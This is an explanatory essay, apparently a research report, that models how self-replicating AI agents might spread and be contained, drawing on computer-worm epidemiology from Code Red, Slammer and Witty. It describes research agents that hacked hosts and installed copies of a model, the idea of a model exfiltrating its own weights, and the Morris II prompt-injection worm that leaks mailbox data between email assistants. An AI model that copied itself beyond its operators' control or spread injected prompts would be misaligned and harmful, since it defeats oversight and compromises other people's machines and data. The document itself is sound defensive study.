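# Containing AI agents that copy themselves: what computer worms teach

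## Worms and AI agents that copy themselves

A computer worm is a program that spreads across a network by copying itself to other machines without human action. *Internet Quarantine* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2003) traces the word to 1982, when Shoch and Hupp at Xerox PARC used it for harmless maintenance programs that moved between workstations on their local network. They took the word from a "tapeworm" program in John Brunner's novel *The Shockwave Rider*. The first worm to become widely known was the Morris worm of 1988, which infected several thousand machines and disrupted communication across the internet.

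Two research teams got AI agents to spread like computer worms, on machines that the researchers controlled. An AI agent is a program in which a language model decides what to do next, acts through software tools and reads the results. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) and *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) each describe agents that broke into a machine, set up a working copy there and let the copy carry on. An agent that installs working copies of itself, or of another model, on further machines is called a replicating agent. Two open questions are how fast one could spread outside a laboratory, and which defences against worms would hold against a program that changes its method when the first one fails. Worms are a sensible place to start because they are the closest comparison whose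 spread has been measured, though the comparison is imperfect.

### How a worm spreads

A virus also copies itself, but it attaches to files that do not move on their own, so it usually spreads only when a user does something, such as opening a document. *A Taxonomy of Computer Worms* (Weaver, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) uses this difference to distinguish worms from viruses, but admits that the distinction is blurry. The US government definition in the IADC Lexicon's *Worm* entry also requires the program to be self-contained, a condition that only some AI systems meet.

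A worm finds a target, gains access, copies itself across, and starts the copy, which repeats the process from the new machine. A host is any machine that can be reached over a network and could run a copy.

Worm authors have found several ways to do each step. To find targets, a worm can try random network addresses, work through a list prepared in advance, or read the infected machine's records of its neighbours. A few worms wait for other machines to contact them, which is slow but produces no unusual traffic. Worms usually get in through a flaw in a service that is always on. The copy may arrive with the attack, or the attacked machine may connect back to fetch it, as with the Blaster worm. The copy can start immediately if the attack hits a running service, or it can take days or weeks if someone has to open a file or restart the machine first.

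Anything else a worm does, such as deleting files or sending spam, is its payload. Payloads do the deliberate damage but have no part in the cycle. Weaver and colleagues report that worms most commonly had no payload, or one that did not work.

### The same cycle with a model file

An AI agent has more to copy than a worm does, and it comes in parts. The weights are the file of numbers that makes up a trained model, and they hold nearly everything that training produced. The research organisation RAND (2024) points out that someone who has the weights needs only computing power and the model's basic design to run the model without restrictions, and the weights themselves may reveal the design. The harness is the software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions. A model without a harness only produces text. The harness runs that text as commands on a machine and returns the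 results as input for the model's next decision.

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, but the developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and lets customers send requests to the model.

| Step | Network worm | Replicating agent |
|---|---|---|
| Find a target | Tries addresses or reads a list | Scans the network and identifies the software on each host |
| Gain access | Uses an attack its author prepared | Looks for a weakness in that host and devises an attack for it |
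| Copy | Sends its own code | Transfers harness and weights, or downloads public weights |
| Start the copy | Code runs, often at once | Installs the software that runs the model, loads the weights and checks that the model answers |
| Repeat | New copy starts trying addresses | New copy receives the original instructions and turns to the next host |

Air and colleagues track this cycle with eight milestones, four for breaking in and four for copying. The last milestone is a replica that answers requests. They treat the replica's ability to launch its own attack as a separate, stricter test. Estimates of spread should use the stricter test, because a replica that works but never copies itself does not spread any further.

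Two rows of the table hide real differences. A worm carries a fixed set of attacks, and Guan and colleagues argue that patching the flaws those attacks exploit has so far been enough to interrupt the spread. Their agent generates an attack for each host and tries another if that fails, so patching one flaw protects a machine only if the agent can't exploit another. An agent may also be able to spread without exploiting any flaw. *RepliBench*, a set of tests published by the UK AI Security Institute in 2025, splits autonomous replication into obtaining the weights, getting them running on new computers, obtaining money or computing power, and keeping hold of the machines. An agent with money can rent a server, which security patches do nothing to prevent.

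The copying step is also harder for an agent than for a worm. A useful language model needs a graphics processor (GPU) with enough memory, which most machines lack. In the design that Guan and colleagues tested, a host without a GPU receives only the harness and sends its requests to a model on a better-equipped host that the agent has already taken over. The host without a GPU extends the agent's reach, but it is useful only while a GPU host responds. A count of infected machines can therefore overstate the number of independent copies.

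AI models are also much larger than worms. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) found in *Inside the Slammer Worm* that Slammer, the fastest worm recorded up to then, was 376 bytes of code and fitted, with its headers, into a single 404-byte packet. The 2001 worm Code Red took about 4 kilobytes and Nimda about 60. A model with 27 billion parameters, stored at two bytes per parameter, takes 54 gigabytes, about 134 million times the size of Slammer's packet. Over a connection of 100 megabits per second, the packet takes 32 millionths of a second to send and the model takes 72 minutes, not counting installation.

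The ratio depends somewhat on how the weights are stored. Compressing them to half a byte per parameter, which is common, would shrink the same model to 13.5 gigabytes, still over 30 million times the size of Slammer. The ratio is higher for larger models. The largest one that Air and colleagues copied, with 122 billion parameters, took about 119 gigabytes, and RAND put the leading closed models of 2024 in the terabytes.

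According to RAND, a file that large should be easier to notice when a closed model is leaving its developer's data centre. Air and colleagues are less hopeful about detection on the wider network, because organisations that work with AI routinely move files of this size. Both can be right, because a terabyte leaving a guarded server that has no reason to send one is a strong warning sign, while a 54-gigabyte download from a public model library to a machine with a GPU is a weak one.

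### Who starts the spread, and what moves

People use "AI worm" and "self-replicating AI" for at least three different things.

One case is a model that leaves its developer's servers on its own initiative. Self-exfiltration means that an AI system copies its own weights out of the environment its operator controls. Air and colleagues distinguish a system's capability to replicate from its propensity to try, and this case requires both. Unlike in the other cases, a closed model would also have to get a very large file past its developer's security and then find hardware that can run it. Air and colleagues note possible ways around these barriers, such as training a smaller model to imitate the large one or substituting a different model. In their tests, closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI could not reach their own weights and installed an open-weight model on the target instead.

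Another case is an agent that people release on purpose. The motive comes from a criminal or a state, and if the model is open-weight, nobody has to steal the weights because they are already public. RAND points out that securing particular copies of a model has no value once the model is public. Training the model to refuse harmful requests does not help much either, since anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away. The hardware can be cheap, since Air and colleagues ran their smaller models on one data-centre GPU that rents for one to two dollars an hour, and stolen machines have no rental cost.

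The third thing that can be copied is a piece of text. In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) built a worm called Morris II that spreads between AI email assistants without moving the models. Many such assistants store incoming mail in a database and, when drafting a reply, add related old messages to the model's input (retrieval-augmented generation). The attacker sends a message whose text overrides the model's instructions. The text includes a command to repeat it in the model's output and a further task, such as including private details from the mailbox. Nothing visible happens when the message arrives. Later, while drafting a reply to an ordinary email, the assistant retrieves the attacker's message, and the model writes a reply that contains both the private details and the attacker's text. The recipient's assistant stores that reply and can then spread the text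 in the same way.

Cohen and colleagues write this as

G(w ‖ x ‖ y) → payload ‖ x

where G is the model, x is the self-copying prompt, w and y are whatever text surrounds it, and ‖ means that one piece of text follows another. The prompt goes in and comes out again with the payload in front. Nobody has to click on anything. A second variant hid the prompt in an image and steered the assistant into passing it on immediately, without the wait for a later email.

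They ran these tests on virtual machines on their own laptops, using their own mail and an email program they had written. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the updated tests, which used 2,000 messages from 20 employees of the energy company Enron. Over a chain of 20 hops, the prompt kept copying itself and delivering its payload nearly every time with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the rate fell to 64% with Gemini 1.5 Pro, another 2024 model. The results show that such a worm is feasible, but not that one has spread through public email. Other researchers have since extended the idea from email to general-purpose agents. *AgentWorm* (2026) describes a self-spreading attack within one large agent ecosystem, and *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes one that crosses between agent frameworks through files that persist between sessions.

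Morris II is a worm by most definitions, but it needs someone else's model wherever it spreads. The people who run those models and assistants can filter the text, change the software or switch off the service. Nobody has that control over a copy that runs its own weights on a seized machine. Morris II is also a short text, so it can spread without the delay of transferring a large model file. The subject here is therefore the escaped model and the deliberately released agent, in which working copies of a model multiply. These two cases differ a great deal before the first copy is out. Afterwards, a defender faces much the same thing in both, a program running on a machine where it does not belong and searching for another to copy itself to.

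### The quantities that decide an outbreak

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of new copies that one copy makes before it is removed. An outbreak grows when R is above 1 and shrinks when R is below 1. If R is 2, one copy gives rise to two, then four, then eight. If R is one half, a hundred copies make fifty, those make twenty-five, and the outbreak dies out after about a hundred additional copies. The conference version of *Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen, 2025) reports that in a laboratory test of the later Morris II design, each infected email client compromised 20 new ones within the first one to three days. R would start at 20 or more unless someone cleaned the clients sooner.

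The doubling time is how long the number of copies takes to double during early growth. It measures speed, which R does not, since a program with an R of 3 might take a minute or a month over each generation. Whether a defence's reaction time, the time it needs to take effect, is long or short depends entirely on the doubling time. Code Red doubled about every 37 minutes, so a defence with a reaction time of six hours would have faced about 850 copies for each one present at the start.

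Growth also depends on the susceptible population, which consists of the hosts that can be compromised and have not yet been. This population is often much smaller than the number of machines running the targeted software. Weaver and colleagues put Code Red's victims at about 360,000, out of an estimated 10 million machines with the web server it attacked, and the evidence suggested that these were nearly all the vulnerable machines it could reach. As the hosts run out, more attempts land on machines that are immune or already infected, so R falls even if no one intervenes. A replicating agent that carries its weights with it needs hosts that have both a suitable GPU and a weakness it can exploit. Air and colleagues think that finding such machines is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory, and they expect it to ease as capable models shrink and GPUs become more common.

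Defences work by changing one of these quantities. In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore and colleagues borrowed the scheme from epidemiology, where the spread of a disease depends on how many people are vulnerable, how long each stays infectious and how quickly they infect others. In a made-up example, a copy that makes a new copy every two hours and stays active for ten hours has an R of 5.

A throttle limits how many new connections a host may open, or how much data it may send, in a given time. This lowers the contact rate, the pace at which a copy reaches other hosts. If a throttle stretches the two hours to twelve, R drops to about 0.8. Quarantine cuts a suspected host off from the network, usually automatically, which shortens the time a copy has to spread. Cutting the host off after 90 minutes would bring R to 0.75. Patching repairs the flaws that let a copy in, and segmentation divides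 a network so that machines in one part cannot freely reach those in another. Both reduce the number of susceptible hosts a copy can reach. If five out of six attempts that would have succeeded now fail, R is again about 0.8.

Deleting running copies raises the removal rate, the share of them that disappears each day. This has the same effect on R as quarantine, because a deleted copy makes no more copies. But a quarantined copy still exists and may resume if someone reconnects the machine. Removal also has to deal with copies that quarantine missed, possibly on machines whose owners have noticed nothing.

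Because R is a product, the effects of partial measures multiply. Halving the contact rate, the time at large and the number of susceptible hosts would reduce the invented R of 5 to about 0.6. Halving only one of them would leave R at 2.5, which is too high to stop the spread. This calculation assumes that the program doesn't change its behavior in response. An agent whose connections are throttled might use them on more promising hosts, which would offset part of the reduction in R.

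## The equations of worm growth

Epidemiologists described outbreaks with differential equations decades before anyone wrote a computer worm. The simplest equation has a single rate and fits the first hours of the July 2001 Code Red outbreak well, but it fits the last hours less well because it leaves out cleaning, patching and overloaded routers.

### Growth until the hosts run out

Suppose that a worm picks internet addresses at random, as Code Red did. The internet of 2001 had 2³² possible addresses, about 4.3 billion, and N of them belonged to hosts that the worm could compromise. If one copy tries v addresses an hour, and each try has a chance of N/2³² of landing on a vulnerable host, then at the start the copy compromises

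K = vN / 2³²

hosts an hour. Later on, some tries land on hosts that already have the worm. If i is the infected share of the N hosts, only K(1 − i) hits an hour produce a new copy. There are Ni copies at work, so in a short time dt they add

N di = Ni × K(1 − i) dt

and dividing both sides by N dt gives the logistic equation:

di/dt = K i (1 − i)

Moving everything that contains i to one side and integrating gives ln[i/(1 − i)] = K(t − T), or

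i = 1 / (1 + e^(−K(t − T)))

where T is the moment at which half the vulnerable hosts have the worm. Long before T the growth is almost exactly exponential, with a doubling time of ln 2/K. Around T it is at its fastest, and afterwards the curve flattens because few hosts remain.

Most of the time a worm takes to spread passes while few hosts are infected. With 360,000 vulnerable hosts and a K of 1.8 an hour, a worm that starts as a single copy takes 5.1 hours to infect the first 10,000 hosts and 7.1 hours to infect half of them all. Going from half to 99% takes another 2.6 hours.

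*How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, 2002) calls this the random constant spread model and lists its assumptions. N stays fixed, so nobody patches a machine or switches it off. Every copy spreads equally fast, whatever its host's processor or connection. Copies choose targets at random and can reach all of them, and a compromised host stays compromised.

The first version of Code Red broke one of these assumptions by accident. Its author had given the random number generator a fixed starting value, so every copy worked through the same lists of addresses in the same order. New copies mostly repeated the work of old ones, so the spread was linear instead of exponential. The version that caused the outbreak was almost the same program with that bug fixed.

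### Code Red in July 2001

The corrected version appeared at about 10:00 UTC on 19 July, and its author had programmed it to stop spreading at midnight UTC. Moore, Shannon and Brown (2002), in *Code-Red*, counted 359,104 infected hosts in less than 14 hours. They monitored a research network that covered 1/256 of all internet addresses, so a copy choosing addresses at random would soon try one of them and be detected. Staniford (2001) published a first version of the logistic model in *Code-Red*, a post to a security mailing list, less than eight hours after the worm stopped, and described it as "late night, hasty math".

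Both teams later fitted the curve to data. Staniford and his co-authors used the hourly number of probes arriving at one site, the Chemical Abstracts Service, and got K = 1.8 an hour and T = 11.9 in US Central time, which is 16.9 UTC. Moore and his co-authors used their count of hosts and got K = 1.6 and T = 16 UTC. With N set to 360,000, the two fits have these consequences:

| | Fit by Staniford and colleagues | Fit by Moore and colleagues | Observed |
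|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 23 minutes | 26 minutes | |
| Infected hosts at 10:00 UTC | 1 or 2 | 24 | Outbreak begins |
| Time of fastest growth | 16:54 UTC | 16:00 UTC | About 16:30 UTC |
| New hosts per minute at the peak | 2,700 | 2,400 | About 2,000 |
| Share infected at 19:00 UTC | 98% | 99% | Disputed |

This is good agreement for a model with one rate. The observed peak is uncertain because a filter meant to relieve congestion cut off the main monitor at 16:30, leaving only sampled data.

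Both doubling times are shorter than the 37 minutes that *Inside the Slammer Worm* gives for Code Red. That figure is probably 1/K for a K of 1.6, which is the time the worm takes to grow by a factor of e (about 2.7) rather than to double. Over a six-hour reaction time, the worm would grow by a factor of 15,000 or 49,000 at the fitted rates, compared with 850 if it doubled every 37 minutes.

It should also be possible to calculate K from the worm's scanning speed. Moore and colleagues observed about 11 probes a second from each infected host, which with 360,000 vulnerable hosts gives a K of 3.3, about twice either fit. The worm's code suggests a lower speed, because each copy ran only 99 scanning threads. *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis* (Zou, Gong and Towsley, 2002) reports that a thread waited 21 seconds before giving up on an address that did not answer. If no address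 answered, a copy would try 4.7 addresses a second, for a K of 1.4. Addresses that quickly refused the connection would raise both figures somewhat. The fits correspond to between five and six tries a second, which is plausible. The higher observed figure may include repeated packets to the same address. An estimate of K from first principles can evidently be wrong by a factor of two, even for a simple and closely studied worm.

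Code Red started spreading again on 1 August, and this time the fit gave K = 0.7. Staniford and colleagues reasoned that, because the program had not changed, the number of vulnerable hosts must have fallen to a little under 40% of its July level, or about 140,000. But Moore and colleagues counted about 275,000 infected addresses that day, 77% of the July figure, and their survey of hosts infected in July found that, just before the second outbreak, only about 32% had been patched. Something besides patching must have lowered K. Some internet providers blocked web traffic to stop the worm, which would have made each copy less effective, but nobody measured by how much.

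Counts of infected hosts can also mislead. Many providers give a machine a new address each time it connects, so one machine may be counted several times. Between 2 and 16 August the monitors recorded two million infected addresses, but never more than 143,000 active in any ten-minute period. Repeat counting inflates the July figure much less, because that figure covers a single day.

### Removal and the threshold

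In the logistic model every outbreak ends with every vulnerable host infected, however slow the worm. Adding removal changes this. Suppose that people find and clean infected hosts at a rate δ, so that a copy lasts 1/δ hours on average, and that a cleaned host can catch the worm again. This is the SIS model, for susceptible, infected, susceptible:

di/dt = K i (1 − i) − δ i = i [K(1 − i) − δ]

At the start, i is close to zero and the bracket is close to K − δ, so the outbreak grows if K is greater than δ and dies out if K is smaller. Since a copy lasts 1/δ hours, R = K/δ, and the threshold is the familiar R = 1. Above that threshold, the infected share rises until the bracket reaches zero, at i = 1 − 1/R, and stays there.

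Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White of IBM applied this threshold to computer viruses in 1991. *Computer Viruses* (White, Kephart and Chess, 1995) restates it using two rates. The birth rate is the chance per day that an infected machine passes the virus on, and the death rate is the chance per day that someone finds and cleans an infected machine. In a simulation of 100 machines with a birth rate five times the death rate, the virus spread and then levelled off, at 80 machines according to the equation. With a birth rate 10% below the death rate, it reached a few machines and died out.

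*Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993) drew on six years of incident reports from several hundred thousand office PCs. Thousands of viruses existed, but fewer than 10% appeared in the reports. The paper attributes this partly to many viruses falling below the epidemic threshold.

A cleaned machine may instead become immune, for example because its owner patches it. This is the SIR model, for susceptible, infected, removed. With s as the susceptible share and r as the removed share, the equations are

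ds/dt = −K s i

di/dt = K s i − δ i = i (K s − δ)

dr/dt = δ i

Now the outbreak grows only while s is greater than δ/K, which is 1/R. It always ends before reaching every host. Dividing the first equation by the third gives ds/dr = −R s, so s = e^(−R r) if nearly all hosts were susceptible at the start. When no infected hosts are left, r = 1 − s, so the share of hosts never infected satisfies s = e^(−R(1 − s)). For R = 1.5 this gives s = 0.417, so the worm reaches 58% of hosts. In the SIS model with the same R, a third of hosts are infected at any one time, indefinitely.

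Code Red combined features of the SIS and SIR models. It was stored only in memory, so restarting a machine removed the worm but left the machine vulnerable, as in the SIS model. Patched machines could not be reinfected, as in the SIR model. Near the peak, each vulnerable host received K successful attacks an hour, or one every 33 to 37 minutes. That explains why many machines were infected while their owners were installing the patch, as Moore and colleagues report.

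Defenders were also far too slow to hold R below 1 by removal alone. They would have had to clean the average infected host within about 35 minutes of infection, but in the last week of July the share of July victims that had been patched rose by only about 1.5% a day.

### Congestion and human response

The logistic curve levels off at its maximum, but the number of Code Red probes began to fall at about 20:00 UTC, hours before the worm's programmed stop. Zou and colleagues built their two-factor model to explain this decline. The first factor is that people removed susceptible hosts as well as infected ones, by patching, filtering or disconnecting them. The second is that the worm's probes slowed its own search for new hosts. Probes to random addresses filled the address tables of some routers, which ran out of memory and restarted.

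Written in shares of the population, with q for hosts immunised before the worm reached them, the model is

ds/dt = −K(i) s i − dq/dt

di/dt = K(i) s i − δ i

dr/dt = δ i

dq/dt = μ s (i + r)

K(i) = K₀ (1 − i)^η

In the fourth equation, immunisation spreads like an epidemic. Few people patch while the worm is unknown, more do so as the number of victims grows, and patching slows when few unprotected machines remain. The fifth equation describes the congestion. The fit uses K₀ = 0.8, δ = 0.05, μ = 0.06 and η = 3, in the model's own time units. With η = 3, the infection rate has roughly halved by the time 20% of hosts are infectious.

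With these values, the infectious share of hosts peaks at about 40%. By then, roughly 60% of hosts have caught the worm at some point, 15% have become immune without catching it, and about a quarter are still susceptible. Without the congestion term, the number of infectious hosts would have kept growing until only about 6% of hosts were still susceptible.

Zou and colleagues conclude that Code Red had reached only about 60% of vulnerable online hosts by 19:00 UTC, whereas the logistic fit puts the share near 100% at that time. If they are right, the vulnerable population could have been as large as 600,000. On 1 August, 275,000 addresses were infected, somewhat more than the 244,000 July victims that were still unpatched. The difference could be hosts that the July outbreak missed, but changing addresses could also account for a gap of that size, so the August count doesn't show which estimate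 is right.

The number of probes did fall, but the cause is less certain. Zou and colleagues infer from the monitoring data that more than 150,000 hosts had stopped probing before midnight, and attribute this to people responding to the worm. Moore and colleagues, who collected the data, say that most hosts stopped in the last hour before midnight, and attribute this to the worm's design. They also found that in August the number of active infected machines rose and fell with the working day, probably because many were office computers that people switched off in the evening. On 19 July, it was already evening in Europe by 20:00 UTC. The model has no term for this daily cycle, and its free parameters could absorb the effect.

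Growth in the simple model is logistic, so it is fastest at exactly 50% infection and slows after that. Zou and colleagues therefore can't support their model by contrasting Code Red's slowdown at about 50% with a slowdown at about 80% in the simple model, because only the later decline distinguishes the two.

Despite these doubts, an exponential curve fitted to the first hours of an outbreak overestimates later growth. *Computer Virus Propagation Models* also extends the random constant spread model to cover how the internet's infrastructure behaves during an outbreak. However, congestion would do little to slow a worm whose copies each generate little traffic.

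### Who can reach whom

In all the models so far, any infected host can attack any other. This describes random scanning fairly well, but two of Code Red's successors in 2001 spread differently. Code Red II, an unrelated program that used the same flaw, aimed seven of every eight probes at addresses numerically close to its own. Nimda used at least five methods, including email and shared folders, and spread widely behind firewalls that would have stopped a scanning worm. Staniford and colleagues note that local scanning is much harder to model, because the spread depends on how vulnerable hosts cluster.

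Local contact can greatly slow an outbreak. White and colleagues found that when people exchange software mainly within small circles, a virus can spread at a roughly linear rate even above the epidemic threshold. An infected machine surrounded by other infected machines has no new machines to infect, so only those at the edge of the outbreak spread the virus further.

To handle any pattern of contacts, draw the network as a graph, with a link between two hosts if one can infect the other. Let β be the infection rate along each link and δ the cure rate, as in the SIS model. The adjacency matrix A has a 1 for each linked pair and a 0 everywhere else. If p is the list of each host's probability of being infected, then

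dp/dt ≤ (βA − δI) p

where I is the identity matrix. The inequality arises because the right-hand side also counts attacks on hosts that are already infected. The right-hand side shrinks exponentially if βλ < δ, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of A, roughly the factor by which the number of paths through the network grows with each extra step.

*The Effect of Network Topology on the Spread of Epidemics* (Ganesh, Massoulié and Towsley, 2005) proves that below this threshold an outbreak among n hosts lasts on average at most (ln n + 1)/(1 − βλ/δ) times the average cure time. (The paper's abstract reverses the inequality, but the theorem states it correctly.) For 360,000 hosts, an average cure time of one day and βλ/δ of one half, this upper limit on the average is 28 days. *Got the Flu (or Mumps)?* (Prakash, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2010) extends the eigenvalue threshold to many other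 epidemic models.

If every host can reach every other, λ is n − 1. The total infection rate of one copy is then β(n − 1), which is K, so the condition is again K < δ. A ring, in which each host has two neighbours, has λ = 2. A star of one hub and 10,000 outer hosts also averages about two links per host, but its λ is 100. To guarantee a quick end, β has to be below half the cure rate in the ring and below 1% of it in the star. The star's threshold is lower because the hub keeps reinfecting the outer hosts and any of them can reinfect the hub.

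A worm above the eigenvalue threshold can still die out quickly. Ganesh and colleagues show that this happens in large star networks at any fixed multiple of the threshold rate. Their condition for a lasting outbreak is based on bottlenecks. For every group of hosts up to a maximum size, they divide the number of links leading out of the group by the number of hosts in it. If β times the smallest of these ratios exceeds δ, the expected duration of the outbreak grows exponentially with the maximum group size. This condition nearly coincides with the eigenvalue threshold in networks where every host is connected to every other, or where links are random and plentiful.

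Hubs have their most extreme effect in scale-free networks, where the share of hosts with k links falls off as a power of k, so a few hosts have a huge number of links. The chance that a randomly chosen link leads to a particular host is proportional to that host's number of links, k, and the host can then pass the worm along k links. These two factors of k mean that the worm grows if (β/δ) × ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ is above 1, where angle brackets denote averages over all hosts. When the exponent of the power law is between 2 and 3, ⟨k²⟩ increases without limit as the network gets larger, so the threshold for β/δ falls toward zero.

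Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani (2001), in *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks*, confirmed this in simulations of up to 8.5 million hosts. They wanted to explain why, in records of 814 real viruses from 1996 to 2000, types of virus survived for many months after antivirus software could detect them, yet infected only a tiny fraction of computers. An ordinary SIS model can produce this pattern only if nearly every virus is barely above the threshold. In the scale-free model, any virus can persist, but the infected share is about 2e^(−δ/(mβ)), where m is the number of links that each new host brings when it joins the network (three in their simulations). If β is 10% of δ, 7% of hosts are infected. In their largest network, the formula gives about 250 infected hosts if β is 3% of δ, and one if it is 2%. Real networks are finite, so in practice they have a threshold, though a low one.

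The result also requires large enough hubs. The companion paper by Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, *Epidemic dynamics and endemic states in complex networks*, finds the usual threshold in networks where very large hubs are exponentially rare. *Epidemics and immunization in scale-free networks* finds fully ordinary behaviour only for exponents above 4.

This applies to programs that follow existing relationships, such as email viruses. *Email networks and the spread of computer viruses* (Newman, Forrest and Balthrop, 2002) studied these viruses by mapping the address books at a large computer installation. It does not apply to Code Red, which could try any address from any host and so did not need hubs. A replicating agent could belong to either group, depending on how it looks for its next host.

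### The first few copies

Differential equations treat the number of copies as a smooth quantity, which is a poor approximation when there are only a few. An outbreak with R above 1 can still fail if its first copies happen to disappear before they reproduce. The standard tool for this early stage is a branching process, in which each copy independently makes a random number of new copies with mean R. *Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms* (Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi, 2005) models the early spread of worms this way and bases an automatic containment strategy on the model.

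Let x be the chance that the line descending from one copy eventually dies out. If the copy makes k new copies, all k of their lines must die out, which has probability x^k. So x is the average of x^k over the possible values of k.

For a copy that scans at random for a fixed time, k follows a Poisson distribution, the usual one for counts of rare independent events, and the average works out to

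x = e^(−R(1 − x))

With R = 1.5, the first copy has a 22% chance of making no new copies. Later generations can also fail, so the total chance of dying out is x = 0.417, or about 42%. The equation for x also gives the share of hosts that escape infection in an SIR outbreak.

The answer changes if the copy's lifetime is random. In the SIS and SIR models a copy faces a constant risk δ of removal, so some copies vanish almost at once and a few last very long. The next thing that happens to a copy is either removal, with probability δ/(K + δ), or reproduction, with probability K/(K + δ), after which there are two lines that both have to die out:

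x = δ/(K + δ) + x² K/(K + δ)

The solutions are x = 1 and x = δ/K. When R is above 1, the smaller solution is correct, so x = δ/K = 1/R, or 67% for R = 1.5.

If a few copies make most of the new ones, the chance of failure is higher still. Suppose that nine copies in ten make no new copies and the tenth makes 15. R is still 1.5, but x, the chance of failure, is 94%. An agent that needs a rare kind of machine might be closer to this case than to the Poisson one. So R alone does not determine how often a small outbreak fails.

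The model assumes that copies act independently and that susceptible hosts are still plentiful. The first version of Code Red violated the first assumption because its copies all tried the same addresses. Any worm eventually runs short of susceptible hosts, but by then chance no longer matters. Zou and colleagues ran their simulation 100 times with a million hosts and ten initial copies, and the runs never differed by more than 0.23% of the population.

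Starting with more copies also makes the outcome depend much less on luck. With R = 1.5, the probability that ten independent copies all die out is about 1 in 6,300 in the Poisson case and 1 in 58 with random lifetimes. Chance therefore protects better against a single accidental escape than against a deliberate release, where the attacker can start several copies or try again. The first three machines that Moore and colleagues saw spreading the original Code Red were not on any of the worm's target lists, so the researchers believe that whoever released the worm had broken into those machines and planted it there.

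## What set the speed of past worms

The early growth of a worm that tries random addresses depends on how many addresses each copy tries per second and how many of them belong to vulnerable hosts. Slammer (2003) and Witty (2004) spread this way, and researchers measured both quantities. The Morris worm (1988), Mirai (2016) and NotPetya (2017) found or entered their targets in other ways, and other things limited their speed.

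### Slammer and bandwidth

Slammer began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003, through a flaw in Microsoft's SQL Server database software. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected hosts doubled every 8.5 seconds and that the worm infected more than 90% of vulnerable hosts within ten minutes.

Code Red spent most of its time waiting for replies. Slammer's whole attack fitted into one packet, so a copy could send packets as fast as the network would carry them, without waiting for replies. Moore and colleagues call Code Red latency-limited and Slammer bandwidth-limited. During early growth, the average Slammer copy tried about 4,000 addresses a second, compared with five or six for Code Red. The fastest Slammer copy that Moore and colleagues observed tried 26,000 a second.

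With 75,000 vulnerable hosts and 4,000 tries a second, the formula K = vN/2³² gives Slammer a doubling time of 10 seconds, close to the reported 8.5. About 87,000 hosts would give 8.5, which is plausible because the count of 75,000 covers only the addresses that the monitors saw in the first half hour. The formula also accounts for the difference in speed between Slammer and Code Red. Each copy of Slammer made about 700 times as many tries a second as a copy of Code Red, but Slammer had about a fifth as many targets, so it should have grown about 150 times as fast. This is close to the difference in their doubling times, a factor of 160 to 180.

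After about three minutes, Slammer reached its maximum of about 55 million tries a second. That was about 730 a second for each of its 75,000 hosts, less than a fifth of the early rate. Copies at the same site were competing for one outgoing link, so additional copies contributed little. The slowdown per host hardly mattered by then, because the average address was receiving a try every 78 seconds. Many sites began filtering the worm's packets within an hour. This relieved the networks, but Slammer had already infected nearly every host it could.

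### Witty's few targets and disputed start

Witty did not wait for replies either. It began attacking firewall and monitoring products from Internet Security Systems one day after the flaw in them became public. Shannon and Moore (2004) estimate in *The Spread of the Witty Worm* that it infected at most 12,000 hosts and peaked after about 45 minutes. With that many vulnerable hosts on the internet, a copy needed 358,000 random tries, on average, to hit one.

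Infected hosts sent 357 packets a second on average and 970 around the peak. The average rate implies a doubling time of 12 minutes, and the peak rate implies 4 minutes. The shorter time fits the outbreak better, because the worm spread from the 160 hosts seen after 30 seconds to 95% of 12,000 within 45 minutes, which requires a doubling time of just over four minutes.

After every 20,000 packets, a copy tried to overwrite a random part of the host's disk. A typical early copy would have done this about 18 times before it found its first victim. Even so, most machines survived long enough to pass the worm on, and it took 12 hours for half of them to stop sending packets. The overwriting shortened the outbreak but did little to slow its growth. A programming error in the worm did more to protect people. *Exploiting Underlying Structure for Detailed Reconstruction of an Internet-scale Event*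 (Kumar, Paxson and Weaver, 2005) found that the worm's address generator skipped about 10% of addresses, so about a tenth of vulnerable hosts never caught it.

Shannon and Moore saw 110 infected hosts in the first ten seconds. One copy trying random addresses could not plausibly have found so many, so they concluded that the attacker had started with either a list of vulnerable machines or a group of machines the attacker already controlled. Kumar and colleagues traced most of these early victims to a single US military installation and thought the list was the more likely explanation.

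Errata Security (2014), a security blog, disputes this. Some of the vulnerable products monitored whole networks, and a monitor could be infected by a packet addressed to any machine it watched. A monitor watching 16 million addresses was 16 million times as easy to hit as an ordinary host. The blog's evidence is leftover memory that the worm copied into its packets and passed on from victim to victim. A hundred listed machines should have left about a hundred different patterns in these bytes, but the packets contained only two.

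Kumar and colleagues had rejected the monitors as an explanation because many early victims started sending before any worm packet had arrived in their block of 65,536 addresses. But Errata Security says the army managed monitors at other bases through that block. Those monitors would have been watching traffic outside the block, which the test would have missed. The leftover bytes seem the stronger evidence, so Witty is a doubtful example of a seeded start.

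### Morris and its own copies

The Morris worm found new targets by reading the infected machine's records for the names of gateways, hosts that trusted the machine, and places where users forwarded their mail. It then tried up to three ways into each host, and it used any password it guessed to enter the same user's accounts elsewhere. It could not have spread by trying random addresses, because there were too few machines it could infect. In 1988 the internet had about 60,000 hosts, and the worm ran on only two makes of computer. *A Failure to Learn from the Past* gives estimates of 3,000 to 6,000 affected machines. Random tries over the whole address space would have hit one of these about once in a million.

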